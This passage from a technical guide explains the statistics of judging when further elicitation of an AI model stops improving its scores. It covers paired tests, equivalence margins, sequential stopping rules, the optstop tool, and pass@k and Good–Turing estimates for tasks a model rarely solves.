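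### The floor that more runs cannot lower

In the table's third column, the smallest detectable improvement stops falling at 3.9 points because extra runs do not reduce task noise. With 160 tasks, it would stop falling at 2.0 points.

The floor is higher when the two systems do well on different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a hypothetical comparison of two models on 198 questions, where D is 1/9, a standard deviation of 33 points. For a two-sided test, going from one run per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6. Two prompts for one model usually have more similar strengths than two models do, so extra runs can reduce the minimum detectable difference further.

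The design effect applies to paired differences as well as single scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, in an experiment with 36 tasks and 13 replicates of each. The 13 replicates of a task therefore carried as much information as about five independent results in the best case and barely more than one in the worst.

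### How noisy real comparisons are

The values of D and W in the example are invented, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the corresponding quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. Wang compared every pair of models on the same questions and, where several answers per question were available, split the variance of each difference into run noise and task noise.

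When each model answers each question once, the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the model's overall score. An evaluator can use this to quickly check somebody else's results. For the running example, it gives 7.2 points, compared with 7.9 from the full formula with one run per task.

Wang also found that paired run noise is typically larger than paired task noise. Models of similar overall ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the task noise, and averaging over repeated runs can then remove most of what remains. Wang illustrates the combined effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

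| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column gives the smallest observed difference that reaches significance in a two-sided test. A true difference of that size would reach significance only half the time. The differences detectable at 80% power are about 1.4 times as large, and fall from roughly 16 points to between 3 and 6.

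Averaging helped even more in a comparison that is closer to elicitation because both systems came from the same model. Wang took two training runs that started from one checkpoint and compared them on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised this to 3.5. Task noise was only about a sixth as large as run noise, measured in standard errors.

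Lowering the temperature does not reduce noise the way repeating runs does. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what code does, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but it was mostly run noise at 0.8 and mostly task noise at 0.2. Repeating runs can remove run noise but not task noise, so lowering the temperature left less noise that repetition could remove.

The observed differences between setups vary from task to task even if the true differences are all equal, because each contains run noise. To estimate D, the evaluator therefore has to subtract (W₁ + W₂)/m from the variance of the observed differences. Wang tested the estimate on a mathematics benchmark with five answers per question, and without this correction it was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions. If the 40 observed differences in the example have a variance of 0.058, subtracting 0.24/5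 leaves an estimate of 0.01 for D. But a variance estimated from 40 values is itself uncertain by about 0.013, so the data could not distinguish this D from zero. A low estimate from a set this small does not prove that the change works equally well on every task, so the evaluator can plan with a range of plausible values for D.

### One run per task

When runs are expensive, the evaluator may have only one pass or fail per task from each setup. The usual method for such data is *McNemar's test*, which counts only the tasks that one setup solved and the other failed. If the setups are equally good, each of these tasks is like a fair coin toss, so the evaluator can calculate how likely the new setup was to get at least as many wins as it had by chance.

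In the example, the run variance of 0.12 implies that two single runs of an unchanged setup on the same task disagree 24% of the time, so the evaluator should expect about ten disagreements among the 40 tasks. If the new setup wins eight of them and loses two, it has gained six tasks, or 15 points. If the two setups were equally good, the chance of winning eight or more of the ten would be 5.5%, just above the 5% threshold. To meet the threshold, the new setup would have to win nine of the ten, a gain of 20 points.

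For larger counts, a common approximation divides wins minus losses by the square root of their sum. For eight wins and two losses, it gives 1.90 standard errors and a probability of 2.9%, which would pass. With so few disagreements, the verdict can depend on the version of the test, so it is best to choose one before seeing the results.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates the minimum detectable difference between two systems from the share of questions on which they disagree. This minimum grows with the square root of that share, so systems that rarely disagree can be told apart at a smaller difference. In that study, a gain of 3.0 points from one technique was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from another, because the first changed far fewer answers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies a one-sided McNemar test to versions of a model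 that developers have optimised to run faster, and detects accuracy losses as small as 0.3%. Detecting a loss that small requires many questions and two versions that nearly always agree. An evaluator who compares agents on 40 tasks has too few tasks, and the agents disagree too often.

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, points out that even a method with no losses needs at least six wins to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, which is 10 points on 60 tasks. A one-sided test requires five. If the new method never loses a task, a true improvement of 5 points would pass the two-sided test on 60 tasks only 8% of the time, and 80% power would require 157 tasks. A method that also loses some tasks by chance needs more tasks.

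Part of Sethi's experiment tested ways of catching and replacing a model's wrong answers, but Sethi discovered afterwards that this part could not have succeeded. The model had already answered 56 of the 60 school mathematics problems correctly, so a perfect method could have fixed only four, and detecting an improvement required six. The only problem on which any method beat the plain model was one where the model had given different answers to identical requests. Before comparing setups on a test with high scores, an evaluator should count how many failures are left to fix.

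Two setups can also differ when an evaluation finds no disagreements between them. If they agree on all 40 tasks, the 95% upper bound on how often they would disagree on similar tasks is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, so a gain of up to 7 points on the wider population remains possible.

### Resolution on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards often show differences that are too small for their tests to establish. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many questions, N*, a paired test would need to detect a difference of a given size with 80% power. It then divides the actual number of questions, N, by N* to get the resolution ratio, q. If q is below 1, the benchmark is too small to detect that difference reliably.

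Kotawala compared five models on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave 40 pairs. Eleven had a ratio below 1, including every pair that differed by 2 points or less and none that differed by more than 5. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten were unresolved. That rose to six when Kotawala accounted for correlated results within each subject. One pair differed by 6.6 points, which would have taken only 432 independent questions to resolve. Because the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, the requirement rose to 13,621.

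Two models can differ even when the ratio is below 1. The difference can even be statistically significant, since one that just reaches significance has a ratio of about one half. Kotawala gives an example in which two models differed by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions, and one version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 while another gave 0.054.

An evaluator can use the same ratio to plan elicitation. If the margin is 5 points and the minimum detectable improvement with five runs is 8.6, the ratio is (5/8.6)², or about one third. The comparison has about a third of the data it needs, so the evaluator should plan for 15 runs per task. The calculation has to start from the margin, not the observed gain. As Jarmak explains, power calculated from the observed result mostly restates the p-value. A small observed gain will therefore always make the test seem to have low power.

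Sample-size calculators can introduce a further error. To find how many tasks a paired comparison needs, people sometimes multiply an ordinary calculator's result by one minus the correlation between the two systems. For three of the five calculators and formulas that Kotawala checked, this gives half the correct number. In one example, it gave 515 questions when the correct number was 1,028.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no gain"

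The new prompt in the example scored 1 point higher with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the gain is far from statistically significant. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed gain gives an upper limit of 6.7 points on the true gain. With 20 runs per task, the same observed gain would have an upper limit of 3.8 points.

Neither of these two results shows a gain, but if the margin is 5 points, only the second rules out gains above it. To claim a plateau, the evaluator needs the upper confidence limit on the gain to be below the margin.

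*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes the same distinction for models compressed to make them cheaper to run. Developers often call such a model equivalent to the original because the two scores differ by a fraction of a point. Singh audited 16 such claims, and none stated a margin in advance. The appropriate method is an *equivalence test*. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and declares equivalence only if the data contradict this. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one in each direction. A plateau claim needs only the test that rules out a gain as large as the margin, because a setup that makes the model perform worse is still consistent with a plateau.

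The same 2.49 standard errors determine how many tasks or runs are needed. If the true gain is zero and the margin is 2.49 standard errors, the upper limit has an 80% chance of falling below the margin. The minimum detectable improvement is therefore also the smallest margin the evaluator can expect to exclude. Excluding a 5-point margin on the 40 tasks takes about 15 runs per task under each setup, or 1,200 runs in total. A claim about the wider population, with D at 0.01, takes about 39 runs per task under each setup.

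These numbers assume that the change has no effect. If it adds 2 points, the true gain is only 3 points below the margin, and the evaluator needs about 41 runs per task even for the fixed set. The number of runs needed grows without limit as the true gain approaches the margin. Singh's tables for compressed models also assume no difference, and they use the 2.49 multiplier, which is correct for a one-sided claim, for a test in both directions. At the listed sample sizes, that test would succeed only about 60% of the time.

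Researchers can easily design a study to detect a difference and then try to use its result as evidence of equivalence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a design that would detect differences of 8 to 10 points, but its equivalence margins are 5 points. The paper corrects an earlier draft, which put the detectable difference at 4 to 5 points. The design has the equivalent of 400 to 550 independent pairs, whereas establishing equivalence within 5 points would require around 1,500 unless a pilot shows less noise than expected.

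*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that limits how large the gain could be. Agents predicted how the results of laboratory experiments would rank, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking and an average of 0 for random ones. The comparison ran the same model, GPT-6 Astra, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Maximum effort took 4.8 times as long at the median and did not raise the score, and the 95% interval excluded a gain above 0.031. If the smallest useful improvement is 0.05, the score had reached a plateau for this kind of effort on these tasks, but if it is 0.02, the question remains open.

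A bound like 0.031 comes from the data, so it cannot serve as the margin in the same test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds to distinguish them from claims of equivalence at a margin chosen beforehand. If the bound is larger than any defensible margin, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. An evaluator who forgot to set a margin can still report the bound and let readers compare it with their own margins.

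### Three verdicts

For each comparison, the evaluator can calculate a lower and an upper limit by subtracting and adding 1.645 standard errors. Together they form a 90% interval, with a 5% risk of error on each side. The comparison then has one of three verdicts:

- **Gain shown:** the lower limit is above zero.
- **Gains above the margin excluded:** the upper limit is below the margin.
- **Unresolved:** the interval includes both zero and the margin.

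Here are some possible results for the 40 tasks with a 5-point margin:

| Runs per task | Observed gain | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +8 | 2.3 to 13.7 | Gain shown |
| 5 | +1 | −4.7 to 6.7 | Unresolved |
| 20 | +1 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Gains above the margin excluded |
| 40 | +2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | Gain shown, but gains above the margin excluded |

The last row shows a gain that is real but too small to matter, which an evaluator can establish with enough runs. This result supports a plateau claim because a plateau allows for gains below the margin. The first row shows a gain but doesn't establish that it exceeds 5 points. That would require a lower limit above 5.

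"Unresolved" results are common in practice. Singh applied a 2-point margin to 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In the older of two collections, 4.9% of comparisons established equivalence, 26.5% showed a difference, a few did both, and 69.2% did neither. In the newer one, 17.2% established equivalence, 6.1% showed a difference, and 77.7% did neither. The newer compression methods changed the models less, but most of the tests were still too small to show that the change was negligible.

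The evaluator in the example can calculate the chance of each verdict in advance. If the new prompt has no effect, an evaluation with five runs per task has a 42% chance of ruling out gains above 5 points, a 5% chance of wrongly showing a gain, and a 53% chance of leaving the question unresolved. With 15 runs per task, the chance of an unresolved result falls to 15%.

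## Adding runs and checking results as they arrive

Ruling out a 5-point gain takes 1,200 runs, and few evaluators would wait for all of them to finish before checking the results. They would rather test each setup in up to five batches of three runs per task, compare the scores after each batch, and stop as soon as the answer seems clear. This can save a lot of compute, but the 5% false alarm rate and the 80% power both assume a single check at the end. Neither holds if the evaluator may stop at any of five checks.

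### How repeated looks mislead

As runs accumulate, the measured gain fluctuates around the true gain. Checking it five times instead of once makes a false alarm more likely, because the measured gain only has to exceed the threshold at one of the five checks.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the effect for medical trials whose organisers inspect the results every few months. If two treatments are equally good and the organisers test at the 5% level each time, they will find a significant difference at some point in 8% of trials with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. The rate for five looks is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because each look includes the data from all the earlier ones.

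Checking the results of an automated evaluation takes almost no effort, so evaluators may do it far more often than doctors do in clinical trials. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times as the answers came in. At a nominal 5% error rate, one standard method produced at least one false claim about the ranking in 30% of simulations, and another did so in 51%. With a single planned check, both rates were below 4%.

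Checking results repeatedly also produces false plateaus. Suppose the new prompt really adds 5 points, exactly the margin. An evaluator who checks the upper limit on the gain after each of five batches, and claims a plateau the first time it drops below 5 points, will be wrong about 13% of the time, instead of 5% with a single check.

Giving up because early results show no gain is worse. After three runs per task, the standard error of the gain is 4.5 points, so the test has only 30% power to detect a 5-point gain. An evaluator who stops at the first non-significant result will miss that gain 70% of the time. Even an evaluator who stops only when the new prompt scores no higher than the old one will abandon a real 5-point gain about one time in six, usually after the first batch.

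### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

In a *group-sequential* test, researchers fix the number of looks and the maximum amount of data in advance. They use a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need, so that the chance of a false alarm across all looks is 5%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes the common choices. Pocock's boundary uses the same significance level at every look, about 1.6% for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict at first and relaxes to about 4% at the last look.

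The table gives the gain, in points, that the evaluator would have to measure on the 40 tasks before stopping and calling the new prompt better. The thresholds in the two corrected columns keep the one-sided false alarm rate at 5% over all five looks.

| Runs per task and setup | Uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
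| 12 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

To claim a plateau, the evaluator adds the same number to the measured gain and checks that the sum is below the margin. After 15 runs per task, the measured gain must be under 1.5 points with the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, or under 0.8 points with Pocock's.

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier but requires a larger sample if the trial doesn't stop early. For five looks and 90% power, Pocock calculated that the maximum sample is 21% larger than a single-look trial needs, and the average sample is 31% smaller when the expected difference is real. Going from five looks to ten raises the maximum further and hardly lowers the average. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary adds much less to the maximum. With three looks, the protocol of a kidney treatment trial, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, needs 560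 patients instead of 546. In the example, Pocock's boundary would raise the maximum from 15 runs per task to about 19, and O'Brien–Fleming's would add less than one. O'Brien–Fleming is usually the better choice for an evaluator who expects a flat score, because they will often need the full sample anyway.

Every batch should include all 40 tasks under both setups, or an early lead may only reflect which tasks came first. The boundaries in the table assume that each batch adds the same amount of information. This holds for a claim about these 40 tasks but not for one about the wider population of tasks, because extra runs do not reduce task noise. If the prompt's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the first three of 15 runs already supply 29% of the final information. An *alpha-spending function* handles this by setting each threshold according to the share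 of information collected so far.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's approach to a leaderboard of models that interpret images. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the test usually saved at least 60% of the work. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the whole benchmark. Most of the savings therefore come from large differences, which become rare as elicitation approaches a plateau. Arviv and colleagues also stop some comparisons early by declaring two models equivalent once their difference falls within a margin, but a plateau claim also requires the upper limit on that difference to fall within the margin.

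### Intervals that allow any number of looks

An evaluator who wants to check the results after every run, without a schedule, needs a *confidence sequence*. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes it as a series of intervals whose coverage holds simultaneously at all times. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason.

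*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a simple construction that divides the permitted error δ among infinitely many looks at the results, with the nth look getting δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). The interval after n results is the observed average plus or minus √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). After 600 runs, with δ at 5%, this is 11.9 points to each side, whereas the same kind of bound for a single planned look gives 5.5. Better constructions give narrower intervals, but allowing looks at any time always widens the interval to some degree. Kotawala found that allowing them roughly doubled the threshold for telling two models apart. Keeping 80% power with a doubled threshold takes nearly three times as many runs.

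The disadvantage was much smaller in Khosravi and Huo's tests on real leaderboard data. With one planned check halfway through, their method did at least as well as the strongest conventional one on five of six benchmarks. But each of those benchmarks is a finite list of questions, and the uncertainty disappears as the list runs out. The result does not carry over to an evaluator who reruns a model on the same 40 tasks, because there is no fixed limit to the answers that can be sampled.

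For comparing two setups, an imaginary bet can give the same guarantee. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses one to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its own prompt. Like McNemar's test, it counts only the tasks that one prompt solves and the other fails. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes half of the current capital on the new prompt at each of these tasks, so a win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The agent adopts the change as soon as the capital reaches 20 units.

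Eight wins in a row are enough for the test to accept the new prompt, compared with five for a one-sided test that checks the results only once. Small gains are a bigger problem. With a stake of one half, the capital tends to grow only if the new prompt wins more than 63% of the disagreements. In the example, two runs of the same setup disagree 24% of the time, so a prompt that adds 5 points would win only about 60% of the disagreements. The capital would tend to shrink, and the test might never accept the prompt. A stake of about a fifth would suit this gain, but the evaluator does not know the gain beforehand, so Khosravi and Huo average the capital of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%.

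PACE rejects any change that has not reached 20 units when the budget runs out. ZayxShawn acknowledges that these rejections include real gains too small to detect within the budget, so a rejection is not evidence of a plateau. The 5% guarantee applies to each change separately, not to a series of changes.

### Stopping because a gain has become unlikely

Medical trials also stop for *futility*, when the remaining data would probably not produce a significant result. The usual measure is *conditional power*, the chance of a significant result at the planned end, given the data so far and an assumption about the true effect. Ciolino and colleagues say trials typically stop when it falls below a threshold of 10% to 20%. Checking for futility does not add false alarms, because it never leads anyone to announce a gain, but it does reduce power.

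Let t be the share of the planned runs completed and Z the gain so far in standard errors, and let b = Z√t. Let θ be the value that Z should reach on average by the end if the assumed gain is real. For a one-sided 5% test,

conditional power = 1 − Φ((1.645 − b − θ(1 − t))/√(1 − t))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose the evaluator planned 15 runs per task, has completed six, and measures a gain of 1 point. Then t is 0.4, the standard error is 3.2 points, Z is 0.32 and b is 0.2. The final standard error will be 2.0 points, so if the true gain is 5 points, θ is 5/2.0 = 2.5. The numerator is 1.645 − 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.055, and dividing by √0.6 gives −0.07. The conditional power is 53%, so the evaluator should continue.

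If the evaluator instead assumes that the true gain is the 1 point measured so far, θ is 0.5 and the conditional power is 7%, low enough to stop. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* lists both assumptions as common choices, along with values in between. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found that conditional power based on the current trend fluctuates widely early on, even when the treatment works as well as planned. An evaluator who wants to avoid missing a gain as large as the margin should assume a gain of that size.

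With that assumption and a 20% threshold, the evaluator can work out the stopping points in advance. The evaluator would stop if the new prompt were at least 2.5 points behind after six runs per task, less than 0.4 points ahead after nine, or less than 1.9 points ahead after 12. The rule lowers the power from 80% to 75% at worst, since at least four in five of the comparisons it stops would have failed to show a gain anyway.

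A futility stop does not establish a plateau, though. If the measured gain is 1.5 points after 12 runs, the conditional power is 11%, which is low enough to stop under the rule. But the upper limit on the gain is 5.2 points even without a correction for repeated looks, so the true gain could still exceed the margin.

The sponsor of a drug trial loses little by stopping once success is unlikely, but in elicitation an evaluator may need the negative result. In the worked example, if the prompt has no effect, completing the other nine runs per task gives an 80% chance of excluding a 5-point gain in a single final test. Those runs may be worth completing even when the evaluator no longer expects an improvement.

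### Stopping when the score is precise: optstop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, an AISI program that instead stops an evaluation once the score is precise enough, whatever the score is. It works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, and checks both whether a single task needs more runs and whether a whole group of tasks does. For the group, it computes a credible interval with a hierarchical model.

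With the settings in the main validation, optstop's main rule is to stop when the 97% interval is less than 5 points wide, or about 2.5 points either side of the score. This causes far less trouble than stopping when one setup is ahead, because the width depends mostly on the number of runs and the model's consistency.

The second rule, called stabilisation, is for scores that would take too many runs to reach that width. After each update, optstop fits a straight line to the most recent widths, by default the last 15, and stops when the slope is almost zero and is not becoming steeper. The name could mislead an evaluator who is looking for a plateau in capability, because it refers to the width of the interval levelling off. This happens in any long evaluation, since precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs.

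When a model almost always fails, its interval quickly narrows near zero, and optstop might stop before a rare success appears. To reduce this risk, if the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual width has to fall below 1 point. It also makes the slope requirement five times stricter.

Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass/fail, ratings and continuous scores) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten runs each. The evaluations ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened and full results from the same data. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%, and between 59% and 84% in the pass/fail settings. The shortened scores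 differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post introducing the program, says that evaluations with fewer planned runs may save less.

A stricter task-by-task comparison confirmed equivalence in six settings and was inconclusive in three, including the low and middling pass/fail tests. Pooling all nine settings gave an average difference close to zero, which is good evidence against a general bias but weaker evidence about any one setting.

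The main validation tested only part of the program. None of the nine settings would have triggered the stabilisation rule. A separate test on synthetic data did trigger it, but with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default. The safeguard never activated either, because the weakest model still succeeded about 5% of the time.

Pilditch tested the safeguard in an appendix, using synthetic data with a success rate of about 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the program continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. However, in this test the safeguard applied to estimates below 10%, rather than the default 1%. At the default, an early estimate of 2.7% would not have activated it. An evaluator looking for rare successes should raise this threshold or set a minimum number of runs.

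The intervals may also be too narrow for claims about the wider population of tasks. In a simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the population's success rate only about 80% of the time. optstop's interval describes the average success rate on the tasks in the evaluation, so it mostly leaves out task noise, which can explain the low coverage. Run noise and task noise were equally large in that simulation, and an interval that covers only run noise should contain the population's rate about 82% of the time.

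### A precise score can still rise

optstop shows when an evaluator knows the score of one setup well enough. It cannot show that elicitation has stopped paying. On the 40 tasks, about 23 runs each would pin down the starting setup's 30% to within 2.5 points at 97%. The same model might score 45% with a better tool, and no number of further runs without the tool would reveal it.

The difference between two precise scores can still be imprecise. If the evaluator measures a second setup independently and just as precisely, each score has a standard error of 2.5/2.17, or 1.15 points. The difference has a standard error of 1.15 × √2, or 1.6 points, and multiplying by 2.49 gives a minimum detectable improvement of about 4 points. The evaluator could therefore miss a real gain of 2 or 3 points even when both scores are stable.

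To compare two setups, the evaluator can apply a width rule to the gain. With a 5-point margin, the evaluator would add runs under both setups until the 90% interval for the paired difference is about 6.6 points wide. If optstop saves runs on scores that are already precise, the evaluator can use those runs for this comparison or for setups that nobody has tried yet.

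## When a pass@k curve stops rising

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. It matters when someone needs only one success and can recognise it, such as an attacker who tries exploits until one works. Every curve of pass@k against k levels off, because a further run can only add tasks that all the earlier runs failed. When the curve looks flat, evaluators may therefore conclude that the remaining tasks are out of reach even though the model could still solve several of them.

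### Estimating the curve

To estimate pass@5 from ten runs, an evaluator could look at the first five and note whether any succeeded, but this wastes the other five. The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, averages over every possible choice of five runs from the ten. Let m again be the number of runs per task and c the number that succeeded. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

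estimated pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

The pass@k estimate is one minus the share of possible k-run selections that contain only failures. If a task has 2 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The estimate is 20% for pass@1, 38% for pass@2 and 98% for pass@8. From k = 9 it is 100%, because only eight runs failed and any nine must include a success.

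The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the correct pass@k when p is the true success rate, but underestimates it on average when p is a measured rate. For a task with a true rate of 20%, pass@5 is 67%. If an evaluator repeatedly took ten runs on this task and inserted each measured rate into the formula, the results would average 59%, while the standard estimator would average 67%. The evaluator also has to compute pass@k for each task before averaging. Inserting an overall success rate of 30% into the formula would give a pass@20 of 99.9%, even if the model never solves a third of the tasks.

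*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the exact variance of the pass@k estimator. For ten runs on a task with a true success rate of 20%, the standard error is 13 percentage points for pass@1, 29 for pass@5 and 31 for pass@10. The estimate is least stable when k is close to m, the number of runs, because there are few sets of k runs to average over. At k = m there is only one set, so the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1. On 40 tasks with ten runs each, a single lucky success on an otherwise unsolved task raises pass@1 by 0.25 points and pass@10 by 2.5. Doubling the runs to 20 would roughly halve the standard error of pass@10 for the 20% task, from 31 points to 16.

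The plotted curve still looks smooth, which can make it seem more precise than it is. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that if a task has both successes and failures, its estimates at different k are all functions of one another. Each estimate is computed from the same number of successes, c, so plotting twenty values of k does not provide twenty independent pieces of evidence that the curve is flat.

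### The last step and the tasks solved once

The final step of the estimated curve, from pass@(m − 1) to pass@m, depends on only one kind of task. A task with no successes contributes 0 to both estimates. A task with two or more successes contributes 1 to both, because leaving out any one run still leaves a success. If a task has exactly one success, leaving out a random run removes it with probability 1/m, so the task contributes 1 − 1/m to pass@(m − 1) and 1 to pass@m. Averaging over n tasks gives

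pass@m − pass@(m − 1) = (number of tasks solved exactly once)/(m × n)

The curve is therefore exactly flat at its right-hand end whenever no task happens to have exactly one success.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example runs the starting setup 20 times on each of the 40 tasks. The model solves 28 tasks at least once, including four exactly once, and never solves the other 12. The last step of the curve, from pass@19 to pass@20, is a rise of 4/(20 × 40), or 0.5 percentage points, which equals 0.2 tasks. If the evaluator runs every task once more, the model should solve about 0.2 new tasks on average. At that rate, it would solve one new task for every five further runs per task.

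The number of tasks solved exactly once in m runs, divided by m, estimates how many tasks the mth run solves for the first time. A task with success rate p is solved exactly once in m runs with probability m × p(1 − p)^(m−1). Dividing by m gives p(1 − p)^(m−1), the chance that the first m − 1 runs fail and the mth succeeds. Run m + 1 should bring slightly fewer new solves, as *Forking* (2026) notes in applying the same identity to unseen continuations of text.

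This is a version of the *Good–Turing estimate*. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953 and largely credited the idea to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working to break the Enigma code. The original version estimates the chance that the next animal a zoologist sees will belong to a new species. It divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If many species have been seen only once, many others have probably not been seen at all. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a similar analysis, which suggested that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words beyond those in his known works.

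An evaluator who tracks the total number of solved tasks run by run can easily miss this evidence. Each of the four tasks solved only once was equally likely to be solved in any of the 20 runs, so there is a 32% chance that all four were solved in the first 15. The last five runs may then add no new tasks, and the evaluator may stop because the model seems unable to solve any more. The estimate of 0.2 does not depend on the order of the runs.

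The estimate is noisy on a small task set. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the zoologist's version is accurate for a large number of observations, but an evaluator with 40 tasks may have only a handful with exactly one success. If the count is four, the expected count could be anywhere from about 1 to 10, so the true rate could be between 0.05 and 0.5 new tasks per run. Even if no task has exactly one success, the expected count could be as high as 3, since a count of zero would still occur about 5% of the time. Another 20 runs per task might therefore solve up to about three more tasks. That is 7.5 points on a set of 40, which is more than the 5-point margin, but only 1.5 points on a set of 200, so a flat end to the curve is much better evidence of a plateau on a large set.

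The Good–Toulmin estimate forecasts further ahead by also using the number of tasks solved twice, three times and so on. If four tasks have one success, two have two and one has three, while the model solves the rest often or never, doubling the number of runs should add about 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 solved tasks. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that this estimate works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that.

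### Tasks that no run has solved

The 12 unsolved tasks have a measured success rate of zero, but their true rates may be above zero, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. A task with success rate p fails m independent runs with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate, which is close to 3/m when m is more than a few dozen.

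| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a 5% task fails every run | Chance that a 1% task fails every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | below 0.1% | 5% |

If a model fails a task in all 100 runs, its true success rate could still be 3%, which would give it a 95% chance of solving the task within another 100 runs. So 100 failures are weak evidence even about the next 100 runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model has less than a 5% chance of solving a task within k runs, an evaluator needs about 58 × k runs without a success. For k = 100, that is more than 5,800 runs on one task.

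Pooling the unsolved tasks to save runs can make the model's success rate on them look much lower than it is. Suppose the true success rate is 1% on each of 40 tasks, and the evaluator runs each task 100 times. About 15 tasks will have no successes. Together they have 1,500 failures in 1,500 runs, which seems to limit their average success rate to 0.2%, a fifth of the true value. But the evaluator chose these tasks because they had no successes, so the pooled runs were certain to be all failures. New runs don't have this problem. If the evaluator runs the 15 tasks another 100 times each, the model should succeed about 15 times and solve about nine of the tasks.

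Picking out single tasks causes a milder version of the same problem. To set a limit that holds for all 40 tasks at once, the evaluator has to allow for 40 chances to be wrong, which raises the limit after 100 failures from 3% to about 6.5%.

On real tasks, a model may succeed rarely or have practically no chance of success. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) analyses public data with 10,000 runs per task from two older open models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 126 of 127 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K in more than 20% of runs. It solved the remaining problem in 13 of 10,000 runs. A test with 100 runs would have an 88% chance of showing no success on that problem, but a test with 1,000 runs would have a 73% chance of showing at least one. The same model never solved 87 of 140 programming contest tasks in 10,000 runs each. The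 upper limit on the success rate for each of those 87 is about 0.03%, so an evaluator can reasonably call any one of them out of reach for somebody with 100 runs and this setup.

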